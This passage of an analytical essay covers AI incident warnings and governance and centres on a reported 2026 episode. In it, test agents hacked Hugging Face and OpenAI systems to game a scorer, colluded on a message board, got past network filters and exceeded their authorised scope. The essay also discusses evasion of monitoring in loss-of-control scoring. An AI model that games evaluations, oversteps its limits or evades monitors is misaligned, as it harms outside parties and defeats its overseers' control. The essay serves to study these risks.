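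According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the codes without the attack. About 700 agents took part, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

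They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The internal team's observation came more than six weeks before the break-in, the June alert two weeks before, and the July outage six days before. Stopping a test takes little time, so even six days was a usable warning.

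OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". One team had seen agents using the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about it or understand its significance. Similarly, in Israel in 1973, most of the senior analysts expected war, but the leaders who relied on them didn't know that they did.

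OpenAI found other signs only when it went back through its training records. During one training run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and in some cases were rewarded for it. In another measurement of such a run, unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally common overall, so counting them without grading their severity would have shown no change. But the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to exchange, rose sharply.

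This evidence is limited because OpenAI searched the records knowing what had happened next, and signals are easiest to tell from noise in hindsight. OpenAI has not reported how often the same behaviour rose in training runs that led to no attack, so nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate.

### Which events were warnings?

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The actions occurred in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which covered several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That split can't show which model is more dangerous unless we also know how many runs each model had.

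The gravest of the actions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, was an agent's attempt to get harmful code accepted into open-source software. Other agents sent malicious files to real people or left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. According to the Institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known real-world harm.

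Whether any of these events was a precursor depends on the danger being considered. The May notes and the forbidden internet access were precursors to a break-in at another company. The June takeover of the package server was also a precursor, but it was itself a harm because the agents had broken OpenAI's own security. The break-in at Hugging Face had begun by 11 July, so nothing after that date could have warned the company.

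The whole attack is still a precursor compared with the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. The 19 actions in the British tests are best described as near misses, because they were failed attempts on real targets.

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last, though that is a guess. The "warning shot" description is well supported, because the agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them against a company that was defending itself. Scores on separate exercises can't show whether agents can do that.

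### What a count of incidents can't show

Incidents are an unreliable indicator because companies choose what to report. None of the early signs in the table became public until after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first disclosure of the agents' message board to 5 August.

OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had six days on its premises. The agreed review period began on 26 June, which excluded the signs in May, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any important removals, and they stand by their conclusions. But they admit that while writing they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

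One disclosure can prompt others. Axios notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Some of that summer's apparent surge in incidents was therefore probably due to companies looking harder for incidents and disclosing more of them.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and had let some agents work for far longer than customers' agents can. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency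 to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The British testers had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. They had also set up some prompts incorrectly. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the Institute's advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

This is a good reason not to use either incident to estimate how often a customer's agent would attack someone, but a much weaker reason to doubt what the agents are capable of. Scientific American also reports that in some of the British runs, agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so impossible tasks can't explain every case. And the companies that build the most capable models routinely test them with their safeguards off.

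Incident counts can also mislead because they rise with use, even if the risk per run stays the same. Suppose that one agent run in 100,000 causes an incident. A million runs a month will cause about 10 incidents, and five million will cause about 50. If better safeguards halve the risk in the meantime, five million runs will cause about 25, and the press will report that incidents have more than doubled even though the agents have become safer. The count still matters because the public is worse off in total.

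Measuring the trend in risk requires the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. The British figures include both, and show incidents in about 8 per cent of runs. Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If seven serious incidents fall at random into two quarters with equal use, the second will get five or more 23 per cent of the time.

A single well-understood incident may be more informative than a count of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* sets out what METR thinks investigators should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have a more capable model.

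### Deciding which incidents to escalate

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They object that current laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Their framework requires immediate escalation, even if no one has been hurt, if a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, its weights get out, or its developer loses control of it. Other criteria cover near misses and sets of small incidents with the same cause.

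Those rules would have suited the Hugging Face case. The events of May, June and early July all involved the same package server, so the framework would probably have grouped them. The takeover on 26 June, 15 days before the break-in, could have counted as a loss of control. But only OpenAI had the evidence, so nobody else could have applied the rules. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting mainly because developers see almost all the early signs and have the least incentive to report them.

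The researchers tried the framework on ten real incidents. It escalated five, including a state-backed group's use of Claude for cyber-espionage, and issued a lower-level alert for two. It discarded the other three: an alleged ricin poisoning plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed, a military case outside its scope, and a case in which AI had not caused the harm. None of the ten was a routine malfunction, so the exercise can't show how often the framework would raise a false alarm over one. They also chose the cases and applied the rules themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

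One proposal for harms that build up gradually across many users is to copy banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Setting the tolerance as a rate per user or per run would account for growing use, but it would need a reliable baseline, and there are still too few recorded AI incidents to provide one.

### Watching from outside

Outsiders could also look for signs themselves. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and weapons monitoring about how to use public information to detect an AI system that has escaped human control. They identify 12 kinds of trace and prioritize three methods: collecting conversations in which users have caught an AI system deceiving them, searching internet records for unexpected connections or copies of a system, and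 comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does.

The paper appeared on 23 June, less than three weeks before the attack, so its suggestions can be checked against it. One of the signs that the specialists considered most useful was a mismatch between skill and goal, such as hacking as sophisticated as a state's in pursuit of something trivial. Breaking into a company to find out how a test is scored fits that description well, but the evidence was in OpenAI's private logs. The paper considered the traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run the most capable models the most promising place to look, but that would have been little help with agents that a developer was running itself.

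The agents left some public traces, including a Hugging Face repository they created in May using other people's login details. Somebody might have found it, but without OpenAI's records it would have been hard to tell from the work of a human intruder. Bollinger and colleagues themselves call public information "complementary, not primary" and rate unexpected connections as hard to detect without a regulator's powers.

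Their approach is better suited to AI systems that are already in use. They cite a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent asked to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Customers notice an outage even if the company doesn't report it.

### A score for loss of control

All these methods wait for a system to do something wrong outside a test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to measure the risk beforehand, with a score made up of three factors:

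loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

The three factors (motive, capability and evasion) are divided into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, cyber skill and deception, and measured with 29 sets of tasks. Multiplying the factors reflects the idea that a model is dangerous only if it has all three, but it also means that very different models can get the same score. A model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion scores 0.064, as does a model with 0.4 for each. If evasion then rose to 0.8 in both, the first model would score 0.512 and the second only 0.128, so the separate factors are more useful for early warning than the total.

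To test the score, they put 13 models through 400 simulated cases in closed environments and counted a failure whenever a model completed a harmful objective without a monitoring model catching it. Across the models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84. For individual models on individual scenarios, it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

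The first figure is high but imprecise. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers also built each scenario by combining aspects that the score already measures, so some agreement was likely from the start. In at least one scenario, the instructions told the agent to hide a copy of a dangerous program, so a "failure" there partly reflected the agent's willingness to follow instructions.

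The results support the claim that capability alone doesn't determine risk. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, and the researchers attribute the difference to how well the models evaded monitoring.

Nobody has yet shown that the score can predict a real incident. GPT-5.2 looked relatively safe by this measure, and about seven months after its release another OpenAI model led the attack on Hugging Face. A good score for one model is therefore weak evidence about its developer's next one. To get warning of such an attack, a company would have to score every new model before letting it run as an agent, including research models that it does not plan to release.

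## Do warnings lead to action?

A company can decide in advance how it will respond if a new model gets a bad score, or it can wait for the evidence and have people weigh it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had written rules in 2026, but both made some of their most important decisions outside those rules.

### Deciding before or after the evidence

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky, who drew up the list of tripwire capabilities, argues for deciding in advance how to respond to a dangerous capability. If a model reaches the agreed capability before the developer's safeguards are ready, the developer delays training or release until they are. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help novices make weapons can still agree on what should happen if it does, and someone who thinks the danger is decades away gives up almost nothing by signing. Signatories also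 make the decision before they have a finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to release.

Keeping the promise is harder, partly because the company that made it usually also judges whether its model has met the condition. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* adds that disputes over whether anyone has crossed a threshold can block joint action, as in climate negotiations. It also warns that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it.

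Competitive pressure can be strong enough to keep a company from acting on a warning, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose two companies' models cross the same warning line. If both companies stop for three months, each loses $1 billion. If one stops alone, it loses $4 billion, because its customers move to the other. Each model that stays in use without safeguards adds a 3 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $3 billion. Even a company that cared about the damage as much as its own revenue wouldn't stop alone, since it would lose $4 billion to avoid $3 billion. Stopping together would cost it $1 billion and avoid $6 billion. Such a company could therefore keep a commitment that binds both companies, even though it would break a promise to stop alone.

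The case for judgement comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026. It points out that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. That is weaker evidence against tripwires than it seems, because governments had mostly not attached a response to those milestones beforehand. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, with human researchers directing and checking them.)

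RAND's position is also closer to Karnofsky's than its warning about tripwires suggests. It recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. If a trigger were reached, planners would have to revise their assumptions but wouldn't be committed to a particular measure. RAND fears that premature rules would favour large companies, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, a loss that nobody could measure later. For dangerous capabilities, however, it accepts that security measures should respond to what a model has been shown to do, without waiting for the model to be widely used, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

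A third approach is to prepare responses that would be useful in many different futures. *Capability-Based Planning* gives the example of Britain, where influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 often was. The paper therefore proposes listing what a government can do in a crisis, such as containing a model already in use, and rating each ability against a wide range of scenarios. The ratings cover whether the ability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it would do to others.

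In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of choosing between abilities. But when the researchers counted only abilities that would decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a model in use qualified in 32 per cent. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the ranking could easily change. Still, it is plausible that an ability that helps a little in every scenario is rarely enough by itself. A government that can contain a model also needs warnings to know when to do it. The paper keeps "pre-agreed signposts" for revisiting the plan.

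Triggers and judgement can work together if the rule sets out what happens when people are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own training and testing. When automated monitors detect that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, staff had traced an alert to a cyber test and let the run continue, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The new rule makes it harder to let a run continue after such an alert, though somebody still has to judge what counts as conclusive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

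### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

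The invented example supports part of this reasoning. A company far ahead of its rivals could stop alone and lose few customers. But if two leading companies are about level, as the strongest developers often are, neither has the significant lead that would require it to stop. The revised promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic chose to make the change, and no test result or incident required it. At the time, its staff were already finding it hard to rule out that their models had reached the threshold for automated research. This is the main weakness of a voluntary if-then commitment, because the company that made it can rewrite it when the condition is close to being met. In Anthropic's defence, it made the change openly, and a promise that a company no longer intends to keep would mislead anyone who relied on it.

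### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives a better test of what prompts action, because the company slowed down several times and explained why.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Incident |
| 7 August | Paused some internal work on Astra | Written trigger, applied early |
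| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Incident, together with Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | Discretionary decision to set new safety requirements |
| September | Paused training of its latest models again | Incident |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Discretionary decision after alignment tests |

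The clearest case of a written trigger is OpenAI's pause on 7 August. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that OpenAI paused some work because it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September, so it had acted 25 days before the rule, read literally, required it to. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

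Astra's earlier warning level also seems to have helped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, when it first treated a model as High. It could therefore finish them in the four weeks between its August statement and Astra's release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model, OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and restricted access.

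The two-week training pause is harder to classify. OpenAI cites both the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons. But the pause covered all its latest models intended for release, not only Astra, which was more than the framework required. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, where the attack had exposed weaknesses. The attack therefore probably mattered more than the possible rating. No written rule set the length of the pause.

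An incident also caused the September pause, but accounts differ about which one. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. An Associated Press report from the same week connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

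OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, rather than in response to a capability level or an attack. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. Staged indicators of cyber or biology skills would not have flagged this problem, because it concerned the model's tendencies.

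The previous model's results did not predict it either. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, with tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date on 1 September, and four weeks later it announced that Astra's successor was not fit to release.

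OpenAI did hold back, but only briefly. It restarted the large training run three weeks after the August statement, and it released the GPT-6.2 models 50 days after confirming that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that companies had settled on the mild word "pacing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A short pause can be long enough if the safeguards are ready when it ends, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are.

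Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is strongest when a decision depends on judgement, as this one did. If OpenAI had decided that the model *did* meet the bar, outsiders would have had no published score they could use to challenge that decision.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the withheld release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Work would therefore wait for evidence of safety, whereas a trigger lets it continue until someone finds evidence of danger. This would help with dangers that have no known precursor, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration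 and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### Have most developers loosened their thresholds?

Some leading developers have loosened what they promise to do when a model crosses a threshold, but the record does not support the common complaint that most have loosened the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's dropped pledge is the clearest example. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Google DeepMind broadened its framework that September by adding a level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI tightened its practice in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

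These changes don't show that most companies have moved the capability levels themselves. To settle the question, somebody would have to compare every version of every framework, tracking changes to the level that triggers a response separately from changes to the response. They would also have to examine how companies apply their thresholds, since a company can keep its written threshold but become more willing to conclude that a model hasn't reached it.

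### Who learns of a warning?

Most of these decisions depended on evidence that only the developer had. Pistillo and Stix proposed in 2024 that companies share each precursor with a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests reveal it, before release. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the precursors came closer to a red line, classifying it if necessary. It would also share the information with institutes in other countries that could keep it secure. Companies should be more willing to confide in an institute than to publish, because it doesn't compete with them. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that news of one company's progress could make others race, and sharing it privately would reduce that risk.

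Pistillo and Stix were responding to a system in which outsiders learned about capabilities late. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published its system card in August, almost three months later. In 2026, OpenAI gave notice of Astra's possible rating four weeks before release, and an official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the White House of the planned delay. This notice was much closer to what Pistillo and Stix wanted, but OpenAI could have chosen not to give it.

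Their scheme would also have missed the earliest signs of the Hugging Face attack, because it covers capabilities that a company finds through its evaluations, and those signs came from ordinary training. OpenAI's leaders missed their significance, so the company would not have known to report them. Incidents can also stay private for months. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites and systems without permission in June, and that the public learned of it only in September.

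The law now requires some disclosure, mostly about harm or about models in general. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a precursor before release, but three months is a long interval when a model can pass through a whole stage in seven months. From January 2027, New York's law will require developers to report incidents within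 72 hours.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the conditions for posing systemic risk. Pistillo and Stix thought this was too slow. The Commission also learns from the notification only that the model belongs to the most capable class, not which dangerous skills it has. The Commission has had to buy the expertise to examine such models itself. In 2025 it invited outside evaluators to bid for contracts worth about €9 million to help its AI Office assess risks including cyber attack, weapons and loss of control. Outside evaluators can check a developer's findings for the Commission if they see the model early enough.

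Developers keep some of their promises separate from these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A regulator would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

The November 2026 letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers, is an example of a government receiving an early warning. Within days, UA.News reported that Burnham would create a committee on AI, and The Straits Times reported that he had called for global action. This was a fast response to a warning about something that might happen in 2027, but a committee and an appeal to other countries are ways of deciding what to do and don't add safeguards to a model.

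### Would a warning shot be enough?

A warning shot is an event that alarms people into acting before something much worse happens. Some researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI think such an event may never come. They argue that a warning shot must meet a long list of conditions to work, and that the most widely discussed candidates each fail at least one.

An engineered pandemic, for example, would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. The evidence of AI's role might also lie in chat records that a company had deleted or never kept. Governments might even respond by using more AI, to develop vaccines and screen DNA orders. A cyber attack on essential services would be easier to notice. In 2021 criminals forced the closure of Colonial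 Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, and Americans queued for petrol. But people are used to cyber attacks, so a somewhat worse one might not change their minds about AI.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test of the argument so far.

| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| It comes early enough to act | Yes, if the danger is an attack that kills thousands |
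| People feel its effects | Barely; no essential service failed |
| It happens suddenly | Partly; the break-in took days, but the details emerged over weeks |
| It surprises people | Yes for many, less for those who had predicted such behaviour |
| AI is clearly responsible | Yes; OpenAI had the logs and said so |
| It turns people towards restraint | Partly |
| A workable response is ready | Yes inside OpenAI, much less so in government |

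On the condition about restraint, OpenAI did slow down, but one lesson it drew from an attack by AI agents was to rely more on AI. It wrote that it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". That may be good security policy, since people can't read the logs of a thousand agents in time.

Politicians and executives disagreed about whether there was a danger to respond to. By late September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, were calling for slower development, and figures in both main American parties supported limits. But President Trump called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", CBS News reports, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, spoke of "doomsday narratives". No government ordered any of the steps in the table of OpenAI's actions.

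The warning shot therefore failed to halt the race to build more powerful systems, but it partly succeeded in bringing about better safeguards before the next, more dangerous model, because OpenAI isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring before it released Astra. The people who make the argument have halting the race in mind, so the events of 2026 mostly support them. Those events are, however, evidence against the broader claim that nobody will act until there is a catastrophe.

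The list of conditions can also make failure look more certain than it is. If each of the seven conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, a single event would have only a 21 per cent chance of meeting them all, but the chance that at least one of five such events did would be 69 per cent. In practice, the chances aren't independent. A government that has no response ready after the first event may have none after the fifth, and each minor incident makes the next less surprising. Preparation can help with the first problem. A legislature can decide beforehand who has the power to stop a training run, even though it can't choose when an alarming event happens or how many people notice it.
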